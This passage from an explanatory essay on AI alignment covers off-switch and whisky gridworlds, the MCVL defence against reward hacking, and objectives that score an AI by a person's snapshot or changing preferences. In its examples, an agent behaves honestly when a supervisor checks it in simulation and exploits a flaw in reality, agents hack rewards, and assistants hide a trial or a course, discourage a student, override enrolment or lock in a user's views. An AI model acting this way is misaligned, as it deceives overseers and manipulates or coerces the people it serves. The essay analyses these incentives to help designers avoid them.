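None of the algorithms gets both cases right. Those that ignore the supervisor's interruptions also ignore the effect of the whisky, and those that avoid the whisky disable the off switch. This is the same trade-off between openness to correction and protection against accidents. The results for Virtual Sarsa were less steady than they appear in the table. Individual runs switched between strategies, probably because training was unstable.

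The behaviour depends on whether the algorithm learns from the actions that actually follow. Earlier researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm was on-policy or off-policy. On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy they are following, while off-policy ones such as Q-learning learn the value of a different policy, usually the best one. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction doesn't predict the behaviour. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet they prove that it converges to the same values as Q-learning, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Everitt and colleagues cautiously suggest that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring.

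A third experiment shows that an algorithm can work around a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 points in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns one more point in either setting. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points.

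Each algorithm ended with the same behavior in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw and were caught. Empirical Sarsa learned to expect the abort and stayed in simulation, where it exploited the flaw for 1 point. The evolution strategy behaved honestly in simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, so it collected the full 3 points and the supervisor saw nothing wrong. Langlois and Everitt think Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable, even though they earn less, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

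The designer can get both gridworlds right, but has to decide in advance how to treat each kind of intervention. If the training data for the whisky case record the move the agent chose rather than the random one that replaced it, the algorithm treats the stumbling as part of the environment. Q-learning then learns to avoid the bottle while still ignoring the off switch. This works only if the intervention depends on nothing but the situation and the action the agent chooses there, so it would not work for a supervisor who examines the whole policy.

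### Judging new training data by present values

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski turned the idea of judging changes by an agent's current values into a working training method. They presented it as a defence against reward hacking, in which an agent's observed reward rises while its performance on the intended task falls.

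The method, MCVL for short, adds a check to a standard learner of the Q-learning family. Such a learner stores each experience (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) in a memory and trains on samples from that memory. Learning from an experience can change what the agent values, so MCVL treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent and stores it only if it passes the check.

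The agent has a reward model $R_\psi$, which predicts the reward for any action, as well as its estimate $Q_\theta$ of future reward. If a new experience brings roughly the reward that the model predicted, it goes into the memory without further checks. If the reward is surprising, MCVL makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then runs both resulting policies from the same starting states and scores each run of $n$ steps with the agent's present estimates:

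$$\hat{G}_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t R_\psi(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n Q_\theta(s_n, a_n)$$

MCVL adds the new experience to its memory if the policy trained with it scores at least as high on average as the other policy. Otherwise, MCVL discards the experience and resets the environment.

This adds a TI-considering step to a learner. MCVL predicts how the agent would behave after learning from the experience, and judges that behaviour by the agent's values beforehand. Those values can still develop, because the reward model and the value estimate keep training on the experiences added to memory.

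The agent has to predict far enough ahead. Opryshko and colleagues tried a version that needed less compute, comparing the policy before and after a single training update, but it did not reliably prevent hacking. One update hardly changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour shifts, many small updates have already changed its values, and the new behaviour scores well under the new values. In their default gridworld settings, the copies therefore train for 5,000 updates before MCVL compares them.

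The tests of MCVL covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. In one gridworld, a version of rocks and diamonds, diamonds earn 1 point per step and rocks lose 1, until the agent finds a switch that raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. In one of the robot tasks, an arm has to reach a target but gets a bonus of 50 points if it holds its tip in a small unrelated region for 15 steps. The ordinary learners hacked their rewards, while MCVL's final performance on the intended task was comparable in all seven cases to that of an "Oracle", a learner trained on the true reward.

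The check may contribute less to this result than it appears to. Opryshko and colleagues also tested an agent without it, whose reward model they permanently froze after initial training on clean data. That agent matched the Oracle in five of the seven tasks. The check made a clear difference in a gridworld where the agent can take a forbidden short cut when its supervisor is absent. There the frozen model contained errors, and nine of the ten runs without the check did worse than the worst Oracle run. The frozen model also led to hacking in a task about watering tomatoes, but that comparison was unfair because MCVL had an accurate model of the world to help it.

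Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. Let $J^*$ be a policy's true expected return on the intended task and $\hat{J}$ the agent's estimate of it, and suppose that the estimate is never off by more than $\epsilon$. Write $\pi_+$ for the policy trained with the new experience and $\pi_0$ for the one trained without it. If the experience lowers the true return by more than $2\epsilon$, then

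$$\hat{J}(\pi_+) \le J^*(\pi_+) + \epsilon < J^*(\pi_0) - \epsilon \le \hat{J}(\pi_0)$$

and MCVL rejects it. By the same reasoning, it never rejects an experience that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$. But nothing ensures that $\epsilon$ is small. If the agent's present values are badly wrong, the guarantee tells us almost nothing.

The method therefore needs clean initial data. Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions of the gridworlds with no opportunity to hack, and for the robots they used random movements, which hardly ever trigger the bonus. In the gridworld where they varied the length of this initial training, MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner when the training was left out. MCVL also can't catch a fault that the reward model has already learned to score highly. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent learns to collect boosts over and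 over instead of finishing the course. In all but one experiment, MCVL scored the two policies using the true workings of the environment, which a real system would have to learn. Detection also became less reliable when they changed the number of supervisors shown on the screen from one to ten, although this didn't affect the task. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

MCVL can accept new rewards. In one gridworld, where the agent's task is to move a box upwards, Opryshko and colleagues added an unexpected reward of 5 points that the agent could collect without neglecting the box. MCVL accepted every experience with this reward. It also doesn't change how the agent explores, so it gives the agent no reason to plan a route around a user.

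But MCVL could still block a correction. An agent might learn to value rocks in its initial training, then meet the user and start receiving rewards for diamonds. These rewards would be surprising, and training on them would produce a policy that gathers fewer rocks, which would score lower by the agent's current estimates. MCVL would then discard the evidence that the agent had the wrong goal. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences, but their experiments do not test this, because the trustworthy data came before the misleading rewards in each one.

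## What is held fixed when the standard is a person's preferences

The remedy for reward tampering carries over to a person by changing one subscript in the real-time objective, from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_0$. This gives the current-preference objective:

$$U_{CP} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's preference state when the AI makes its plan. Carroll and colleagues call the objective "initial reward".

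Bob starts out unconverted, so he gives −100 to exposure and 10 to inaction, and only these scores now count. Over three steps, constant exposure scores −300 and inaction scores 30. Under the real-time objective, the same two plans scored 100 and 30. Over $H$ steps, exposure scores $-100H$ and inaction scores $10H$, so a longer horizon doesn't change the ranking. The result would also be the same if converted Bob gave exposure a million points instead of 100. This objective doesn't require comparing unconverted Bob's points with converted Bob's, which was a contested step in the defence of the real-time objective. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so her AI trainer leaves her on the couch.

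### Taking a snapshot or reading again

An AI can take a snapshot of the person's preferences once and use it for good, as the formula above does. It can also read their preferences again at every step $t$ and make a new plan that looks $H$ steps ahead. It then maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}, s_{t+i+1})$$

where $i$ counts the steps from the present one and $\theta_t$ is the latest reading. Carroll and colleagues call this version essentially identical to the TI-ignoring agent.

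The two versions act differently when something other than the AI changes the person. Suppose a friend converts Bob at step 5. An AI with a snapshot of unconverted Bob keeps doing nothing, and since inaction reverses the conversion, Bob soon has his old views back. An AI that re-reads his preferences would never have converted him itself, but it finds that he now gives exposure 100 points, so it exposes him at every step from then on and he stays converted.

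Re-reading the user's preferences works better in the case of clickbait. An AI that relies on a snapshot of a trusting user's preferences serves clickbait indefinitely, even after the user has become disillusioned with it. An AI that re-reads the preferences switches to ordinary news at that point, though it has already done the damage.

Retraining a reward model from time to time is somewhere in between. Each new model reflects more recent preferences, but the AI has had time to influence them. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that periodic retraining would be enough.

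If the AI uses a permanent snapshot of the person's preferences, its goal never changes, so it makes no difference whether it considers time inconsistency (TI-considering) or ignores it (TI-ignoring). If the AI re-reads the preferences later, its goal can change and the distinction matters. A TI-considering AI could then protect its current goal by preventing the person's preferences from changing or by preventing the person from telling it that they have changed.

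### People act on their preferences

The results about reward tampering relied on the reward function being private to the agent. Everitt and colleagues use a rule for influence diagrams that shows why this matters. If every path from some quantity to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that quantity is to make it more informative about something else. A private reward function scored by the present one meets this condition, because it can affect the world only by changing what the agent does. (The rule doesn't protect a TI-considering agent's reward function, because the analysis treats its later selves as separate agents.)

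A person's preferences don't meet the condition. In the model that Carroll and colleagues use, the probability of what happens next has the form

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The next state of the world, $s_{t+1}$, can depend on the person's preference state $\theta_t$ as well as on the AI's action, because the person acts too. This leaves a path from the AI's action to the score:

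$$a_0 \rightarrow \theta_1 \rightarrow \text{what the person does} \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2)$$

The last term uses today's preferences, as the remedy requires, and the path doesn't pass through any later action of the AI. The path therefore exists even if the AI keeps a permanent snapshot of those preferences or plans as if its own goal will never change.

Suppose Alice's assistant scores what she eats by the preferences she had on the day she asked for help with her health. It can refuse to order fast food, but she can go out and buy a burger herself. Her later preferences aren't part of the score, but they affect what she eats, so the assistant can raise its score by keeping her from wanting burgers.

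A more detailed example is a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. Carroll and colleagues give the human a preference about which job to do:

$$R_\theta = \text{change in game score} + \theta \cdot (\text{onions delivered}) + (1-\theta) \cdot (\text{plates delivered})$$

The last two terms count only the human's own deliveries. A soup needs three onions and one plate and adds 25 points to the game score. People come to enjoy what they do, so each onion the human puts in a pot moves $\theta$ halfway to 1, and each plate they deliver moves it halfway to 0.

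The human starts at $\theta = 0$, so they care only about the game score and plates. They wander to the far side of the kitchen and could easily put an onion in a pot on the way back. This would help the team, but it would move $\theta$ to ½, making each onion or plate they deliver worth half a point to them. They would then prefer to work with onions, because the onions for one soup would bring 1.5 points and the plate only 0.5. Judged by the snapshot of their preferences at $\theta = 0$, a soup is worth 26 points if the human delivers it and 25 if the robot does, so the robot has a reason to block the human before they pick up the onion.

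Carroll and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't train a robot or calculate its best policy. Only one point in 26 is at stake, and the robot has to weigh it against whatever the extra onion would do for the team. But the example shows that an AI can have a reason to interfere with someone's preferences even though its score ignores any change in them.

This path is missing in Bob's case only because the example is so simple, with just one state of the world and nothing Bob does counting towards the score. How far privacy fails for a real person depends on how much of the outcome their own conduct decides. Their conduct may decide very little when a system controls the heating in an empty building, but it decides nearly everything when the system is a health assistant, a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

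### Basic preferences, beliefs and moods

Because a preference state includes beliefs and emotions, a snapshot of it includes much more than a person's values. Carroll and colleagues ask whether changes in "derived" preferences should count in the same way as changes in "fundamental" ones, and cite Dietrich and List's *Where do preferences come from?* (2013). A derived preference rests on a belief. For example, someone may want to take an umbrella only because they expect rain, while their fundamental, or basic, preference is to stay dry.

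Suppose that Alice takes a daily supplement because she believes it has an 80% chance of preventing her migraines. Relief is worth 10 points to her and the nuisance of taking the supplement costs 2. If $b$ is the probability that it works, taking it is worth

$$10b - 2$$

With $b = 0.8$ this comes to 6 points, compared with 0 for not taking the supplement. Then a clinical trial shows that the supplement works only 10% of the time, and at $b = 0.1$ taking it is worth −1.

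If the AI's snapshot includes Alice's belief, taking the supplement still scores 6 after the trial. Alice would stop taking it if she read the results, which would lower the AI's score by 6, so the AI has a reason to keep them from her. If the snapshot includes only the 10 and the −2, and the AI uses the trial's figure for $b$, taking the supplement scores −1. The AI then has a reason to tell her about the trial, because she would stop taking the supplement. Holding only basic preferences fixed therefore leaves room to learn facts, and can even reward the AI for teaching them.

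This works only if the AI fills in the right beliefs. If it scored the supplement by whatever Alice believed at the time, it could earn 6 points by persuading her that the trial was a fraud, which is the same problem the real-time objective has. Carroll and colleagues suggest evaluating every step as the person would under correct beliefs, so that the AI gains nothing by deceiving them. Someone then has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is fairly easy for a supplement that has been tested in a good trial but much harder for a political or religious conviction.

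Hunger and other passing states cause a different problem. A snapshot of someone's preferences taken just after breakfast gives a low score to serving them breakfast, and a permanent snapshot would apply that score every morning. One solution is to treat hunger as part of the state of the world, $s_t$. The person's fixed reward function can then give breakfast a high score when they are hungry and a low one when they are full.

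But a designer could move anything into $s_t$ in this way, including whether Bob is a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues consider moving all of $\theta$, which most straightforwardly gives the real-time objective again, written as a single reward function. The protection a snapshot gives therefore depends on where the designer draws the line between the person's circumstances and their preferences. Most people would count hunger as a circumstance and a political conversion as a change in preferences, but it is less clear how to classify Diana's tiredness or a depression that lasts for months.

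People may also have no layer of basic preferences. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, a snapshot of someone's preferences records their conclusions without the reasoning behind them, so it can't show what they would conclude in a new situation. The objective could hold the person's values fixed instead, but Tan and colleagues doubt that a reward function can represent those either, partly because people may have values that they can't measure on a single scale.

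### Why reward models mix them together

Reward models don't make these distinctions, because of how developers learn them from people's choices. The most common method assumes that people choose better options more often but not always. The probability that someone makes the choice $c$ is then

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

$U$ is the utility the person gets from the result, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible results, and $\beta$ controls how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality.

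If $\beta$ is 1 and Alice chooses the supplement over nothing 88% of the time, the formula implies a difference in utility of $\ln(0.88/0.12)$, or about 2. She might make those same choices because she likes the supplement, because she overrates its effect, or because she is answering the questions in the middle of a migraine. The formula allows only for random error, so anything that consistently pushes her choices in one direction is included in $U$. Carroll and colleagues note that developers generally also assume people have full information when they choose, which makes a false belief look like a preference.

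Developers could write known biases into the formula, but they would have to know all the important ones. Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases and preferences together. Tan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that limits this approach. The same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, and favouring simpler explanations does not always single out the sensible one. Nor does favouring them rule out that a person is systematically acting against their own preferences. More data of the same kind would not help, so separating basic preferences from beliefs and moods requires assumptions about people that cannot be inferred from their choices.

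### When training takes a snapshot

Developers often train AI systems by first learning a reward model from human feedback, then using reinforcement learning to find behaviour that the model scores highly. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot for a user called Charlie. Its developers learn a reward model from his current preferences and use it to score all the long simulated conversations on which they train the chatbot. If Charlie currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

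This kind of training matches the current-preference objective when giving the feedback does not noticeably change Charlie's preferences and the training adds up scores over many turns of conversation. If the feedback comes from many people, the system must also be able to tell from the conversation what preference state a user is in, users in the same state must tend to change in the same ways, and training must cover the states that real users will be in.

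If those further requirements are not met, the reward model blends the judgements of different people at different times. The blend is still a fixed standard, but it may not match what anyone has ever wanted. Carroll and colleagues expect it to create undesirable incentives of its own, unless it happens to weight the combined preferences correctly.

Other ways of collecting and using feedback resemble other objectives.

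| Feedback and training | Preferences that score each step |
|---|---|
| Developers learn what the user wants at the start, then train over long conversations | The user's at the start |
| The user rates every reply as it comes, and training adds up the ratings | The user's at that moment |
| The user rates the whole conversation when it is over | The user's at the end |
| People compare single replies, and training looks no further than the next reply | The rater's, for that reply only |

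The first row is the current-preference objective and the second is the real-time objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for chatbots, fits the last row if a step is a whole reply. If a step is a single token (a word or part of one), the method is closer to the third row. Raters judge a reply after reading all of it, and by then it may have flattered or persuaded them. When the rater is not the user, as is often the case, the direct incentive is to influence the rater.

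Carroll and colleagues present these as rough comparisons, but the comparisons do show that training on human preferences doesn't by itself determine whether a system has a reason to keep people's preferences from changing. That depends on when people give their feedback and how far ahead the system is trained to optimize.

### How quickly a snapshot goes out of date

A snapshot of a person's preferences is a good guide as long as the person would still give roughly the same answers. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, measures how long that is for one kind of moral judgement. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including their number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would give them, and their past violent crimes.

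The researchers recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, and based their results on the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. The researchers reordered the features and sometimes swapped the patients' sides so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. In the easiest of the six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

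On average, between 6% and 20% of people's answers to a repeated comparison differed from the answer they gave most often. Answers were less stable when the comparison was difficult and when participants considered more features or took longer to decide. Because the figures include people who changed their answer within a single session, some of this inconsistency would be present however recent the snapshot was. The figures therefore don't show how quickly a snapshot becomes outdated.

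A better measure of ageing comes from fitting a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The researchers had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for chance agreement:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{p_{observed} - p_{chance}}{1 - p_{chance}}$$

For example, if two models agree on 90% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, stability is 0.8. Stability tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

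That average covers people who behaved very differently. The researchers divided participants at the median on both measures:

| | Stable models | Unstable models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unstable answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models often contradicted themselves on particular cases, though their general way of deciding hardly changed. A snapshot of their preferences is therefore imprecise, but it doesn't go out of date. Collecting more answers would make it more precise, whereas measuring their preferences again at every step would mostly pick up noise.

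The 153 people who were unstable on both measures are a bigger problem for the objective. A neural network trained on one person's answers made errors on new cases 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the most stable group. The group's error rate also rose over time when the researchers trained a model on a single session and tested it on later ones. The increase was significant when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for the second. Random inconsistency around fixed preferences would make the error rate high but wouldn't make it rise, so something had shifted for these people within days.

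The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and people may hold more firmly to preferences about their own lives. But two weeks is short compared with the time someone might use a personal assistant, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods. No AI was trying to influence the participants, so the drift is closer to the natural evolution of preferences, though answering the questions may have led some of them to reconsider. An AI that relies on a snapshot of a person's preferences for months would have to deal with at least this much change, and the current-preference objective can give the AI a reason to prevent that change.

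## How the objective rewards blocking learning and changes of mind

Preventing a change in someone's preferences raises an AI's score if the change would lower the score by more than preventing it does. Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the total future score, judged by today's preferences, if the person acts on the preference state $\theta$ from now on and the AI maximizes its score.

Suppose an experience, such as a course or a conversation, is worth $b$ points by today's preferences. With probability $p$ it changes the person from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$, and otherwise it leaves them as they were. The AI can block the experience at a cost of $c$ points. Its expected scores are

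$$\text{allow: } b + (1-p)\,V_0(\theta_0) + p\,V_0(\theta_1)$$

$$\text{block: } V_0(\theta_0) - c$$

Blocking scores higher when

$$p\,[V_0(\theta_0) - V_0(\theta_1)] > b + c$$

The left side is the expected loss from the change, and the right side is the loss from preventing it, including the points the experience would have added.

### A law student and a music course

In an example with invented numbers, a law student is thinking of joining a music course. By the student's current preferences, a week of studying law is worth 1 point and a week of studying music 0.2. The course itself is worth 3 points, because the student expects to enjoy it. There is a 25% chance that it will lead them to give up law for music. Their AI assistant loses 1 point if it keeps them away from the course. Blocking the course therefore raises the assistant's score only if it prevents an expected loss of more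 than 4 points from the student giving up law.

| Weeks to go | Score if the student stays in law | Score if the student switches to music | Expected loss | Does blocking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | No |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 | Break-even |
| 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 | Yes |

With 40 weeks to go, the assistant's expected score is 39 points if it blocks the course and 35 if it doesn't (3 for the course, plus a 75% chance of 40 and a 25% chance of 8). With 10 weeks to go, the expected score is 9 if it blocks the course and 11 if it doesn't, so it leaves the student alone. Over $H$ weeks, the expected loss from allowing the course is $0.25 \times 0.8 \times H = 0.2H$, which exceeds the 4 points lost by blocking it when $H$ is above 20.

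Long horizons favour freezing here, just as they favoured steering under the real-time objective. In both cases the AI loses some reward once and gains some at every later step. Over 200 weeks, blocking gives the AI a higher total reward if the student's chance of switching exceeds just 2.5%. An assistant that plans over several years could therefore have a reason to keep the student away from anything with even a slight chance of changing their direction.

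The objective gives the most reward for preventing lasting changes. If the student's enthusiasm for music wore off after ten weeks, the loss would be at most 8 points and the expected loss would be 2, however far ahead the assistant planned. Preventing a temporary interest therefore isn't worthwhile under this objective, though preventing a new vocation is.

The loss also exists only when outcomes are judged by the student's current preferences. Suppose that after switching, the student would give 1 point to a week of music and 0.2 to a week of law, and so would be as satisfied as before. Under the real-time objective, allowing the course would then score 3 + 40 = 43 whether or not the student switched, and blocking it would score 39, so an assistant with that objective would allow the course.

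The current-preference objective penalizes learning only when it would lead the student to act in ways they would score lower today. A seminar on contract law might have a high value for $b$ and little chance of changing what the student wants, so the assistant would recommend it. The assistant doesn't consider whether the student would be changing their mind for a good reason, because the condition contains no term for reasons.

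### Ways of preventing a change

The easiest way to block an experience is often not to mention it. If the student asks which electives fit their timetable, the assistant can leave the music course off the list and lose nothing unless the student finds out. In the example of Alice's supplement, a snapshot that included her mistaken belief gave the AI a similar reason to keep the clinical trial from her.

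An assistant can also discourage the student without ruling the course out, for example by dwelling on the workload or booking a study group for the evening of the class. With 40 weeks to go, attending lowers the expected score by 5 points, because the course adds 3 and the expected loss is 8. If the assistant can halve the student's chance of attending, it gains 2.5 points, so discouraging the student raises the expected score overall as long as doing so loses fewer than 2.5 points elsewhere.

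If the student has already switched to music, the assistant can try to argue them back. The same condition applies, except that $p$ is now the chance that the argument works and $b$ is zero, because the student has already taken the course. Suppose arguing also loses the assistant 1 point and works a quarter of the time. Arguing then raises the assistant's expected score if more than five weeks remain, whereas blocking the course does so only if more than 20 remain. Only an assistant with a permanent snapshot would argue like this. One that re-reads the student's preferences after the switch would start to support the music, so it could gain from freezing the preferences only by acting before the switch.

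The assistant doesn't need a concept of preferences to do this. It may only have learned from earlier students' records that those who took the music course went on to spend fewer weeks on law. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that recommender systems have to model users' changing preferences implicitly, as part of the environment, to score well.

The definition of an influence incentive doesn't cover some of this behaviour, because it compares the AI's best policies with doing nothing. If the student would have found the course without help, keeping them away from it changes how their preferences develop, so it counts as influence. But if they would never have heard of it without the assistant, leaving it off the list may have the same effect as doing nothing. In that case it doesn't count as influence, even though the assistant had information about the course and scored higher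 by omitting it. The definition will miss more of these cases as people rely more on AI systems to find out what their options are.

### Overriding the person instead

The calculation assumed that a student who comes to prefer music also gets to study it. If the assistant handles enrolment, it may have a say in that. Suppose that after a change of mind it can keep the student in law classes for a share $k$ of the remaining weeks, at no cost to its score. Then

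$$V_0(\theta_1) = H\,[k + 0.2\,(1-k)]$$

and the expected loss over 40 weeks is $8(1-k)$.

| What the assistant does after the change | $V_0(\theta_1)$ over 40 weeks | Expected loss | Does blocking the course pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the student study music | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Keeps the student in law for half the weeks | 24 | 4 | Break-even |
| Keeps the student in law throughout | 40 | 0 | No |

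Designers face a dilemma because an AI that will obey the person's later wishes gains by preventing those wishes from arising, while one that will ignore them has less need to freeze the person's preferences, since it can override whatever they come to want. The student with an obedient assistant may never hear of the music course. With a disobedient assistant, the student can take the course and fall in love with music, but the assistant will enroll them in law anyway. Adding a rule that the AI must follow the user's latest instructions would therefore strengthen the incentive to freeze preferences, unless the designers also changed how the AI scores the future.

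People usually resist being overridden, and their resistance can make freezing their preferences worthwhile again. Suppose the assistant can keep the student in law throughout, but each week loses $d$ points to quarrels and missed classes. A week of unwilling law study then scores $1 - d$, which the assistant still prefers to a week of music if $d$ is below 0.8. Over 40 weeks, the expected loss from the course is $0.25 \times 40d = 10d$, which exceeds 4 once $d$ is above 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the assistant would override a student who had already changed, but would rather prevent the change. A person's willingness to defend new preferences therefore gives the AI a stronger reason to stop those preferences from forming.

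How much an AI can override people's choices depends on its powers. A chatbot that only gives advice can hardly override them, so if its score depends on what people do, it has to influence their thinking. A system that controls someone's money or schedule can enforce their old preferences directly. Giving an AI more control could therefore lead it to manipulate people less but coerce them more.

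A TI-ignoring assistant that re-reads the person's preferences partly escapes the dilemma. It plans as if it would go on enrolling the student in law, so it has little incentive to block the course. If the student does switch, it re-reads their preferences and enrols them in music. As in the gridworld, the good result depends on the assistant being wrong about its own later behaviour. But it is wrong only about its own actions. If students enrol themselves, it correctly predicts that one who prefers music will sign up for music, and the original condition applies. A TI-considering assistant also predicts that it will follow the student's new preferences, so it has the full incentive to block the course. This fits the tendency of such agents to protect their current goal.

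### Converted Bob, Charlie and the kitchen

In the conspiracy example, one of three cases that Carroll and colleagues give, the outcome can depend heavily on when the AI records Bob's preferences. If Bob is not yet a conspiracy theorist, the current-preference objective protects him from becoming one. If he already is one, he gives 100 points to exposure and −100 to inaction, so over three steps constant exposure scores 300 and inaction −300. The AI therefore exposes him at every step, which keeps him converted, although a single step without exposure would have restored his old views.

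Carroll and colleagues then allow for a small chance that Bob recovers at random despite the exposure. If he does, he values exposure at −100 and wants the AI to stop. But the AI still counts the next exposure as 100 points, so it carries on and converts him again.

The AI in this case both overrides Bob and freezes him, but it doesn't freeze him to raise its score. Nothing Bob does counts towards the score, so $V_0(\theta_0)$ and $V_0(\theta_1)$ are equal and the blocking condition can't hold. The AI exposes him because exposure earns 100 points, and exposure happens to keep him converted. If another action also scored 100 but let him recover, the objective would rank the two equally. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, the AI still has an influence incentive. Whether freezing is a side effect or a source of reward matters to a designer, because giving the AI a harmless way to earn the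 same points could help Bob, whereas the law student's assistant gains from the student not changing.

Charlie's therapy chatbot is a more troubling case because people go to therapy in order to change, and the chatbot was trained on judgements he made while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. Suppose he believes that his friends invite him only out of pity, and he gives high scores to replies that agree. The chatbot then agrees with him because agreement earns points, much as exposure does in Bob's case. If its score also covers what Charlie does between sessions, it may have the same kind of incentive as in the law student's case. Suppose he currently scores a quiet evening at home above an evening with friends. If he began to doubt his belief, he would go out more, which would lower the total. The objective would therefore reward the chatbot for steering him away from anything that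 might make him doubt it, such as a frank talk with one of those friends.

This result depends on what Charlie wanted at the start. Someone who begins therapy hoping to be challenged might score uncomfortable questions highly, and a chatbot trained on those scores would ask them. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Charlie endorses the thoughts that harm him, so his initial preferences include little or no wish to be challenged.

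In the *Overcooked* kitchen, the objective can create a small incentive to block changes in the human's preferences. With three onions to every plate, the human prefers onion work once $3\theta > 1 - \theta$, or $\theta > ¼$, where $\theta$ is the weight they give to onions. Their first onion raises $\theta$ to ½, and the next two raise it to ¾ and ⅞, so helping with a single onion can start a lasting change of role.

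By the snapshot, each soup that the robot delivers instead of the human loses one point, so if $n$ soups remain and the human would stick to onions, the change loses $n$ points. The robot has to weigh this loss against the value of the onion itself. As a rough guide, if the onion adds a third of a 25-point soup that the team would otherwise not make, it is worth about 8.3 points, and blocking raises the score only if at least nine soups remain. If the robot would have fetched that onion anyway, its value is close to zero, and blocking the human raises the score even when very few soups remain.

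In the same kitchen, a robot with the real-time objective would block the other counter, where the plates are, until the human gives up and starts carrying onions. It would do this because a human who has come to love onions gets up to 3 points per soup from their own work, while one who loves plates gets only 1. With either objective, the robot interferes instead of letting the human find out which job they like.

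All three cases are constructed, and Carroll and colleagues did not train a system on any of them. They chose the reward functions and the rules by which people change, and they assumed that the AI knows both. They describe their examples as existence proofs. One such case refutes the idea that ignoring changes in preferences removes every incentive to influence them, but it doesn't show how often a real system would find freezing worthwhile. That would depend on the values of $p$, $b$ and $c$ for real people, and on whether the system could learn them. Carroll and colleagues leave more realistic settings with human data to future work.

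### Lock-in across a society

Carroll and colleagues adapted the term "reward lock-in" from debates about "value lock-in", in which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill are concerned with whole societies over the very long term. Reward lock-in happens to one person, when an AI keeps them in the same state for as long as they interact with it. The two could overlap if people throughout a society used such systems for long periods.

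MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it sets. He sees a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) counts this among his contentious claims, along with the idea that society is relatively plastic today. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which global value lock-in happens at a certain time if powerful actors might have adopted many different values before then, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to leave it.

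One mechanism in the essay resembles a permanent snapshot on the scale of a state. A dominant power writes a constitution and builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in all areas, whose goal is to enforce it. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and, as later versions learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal. MacAskill likens this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to settle disputes about the US Constitution.

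Overriding and freezing also occur at this scale. An AGI that commands the police and the army can enforce the constitution on citizens who have stopped believing in it. If the rulers could design the next generation's preferences, they would have nobody to override. MacAskill thinks the population of a future dictatorship would be more likely to endorse the regime than to secretly hate it, and the rulers would not need surveillance if they knew that nobody would ever rebel.

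People could also freeze their own preferences. MacAskill expects that technology will eventually let people choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that some will use it to make their faith or party loyalty unshakeable. He adds that social pressure could push ordinary people to do the same with the views their community requires.

These kinds of lock-in come from what people choose to do with powerful technology. They don't require an AI that scores the future by someone's current preferences, and some don't require AI at all. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's view that a predominant culture "tends to entrench itself", but argues that no lock-in would last forever, because even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This argument doesn't address harm over much shorter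 periods, such as the 40 weeks in which the law student can lose a career.

### A feedback loop without a motive

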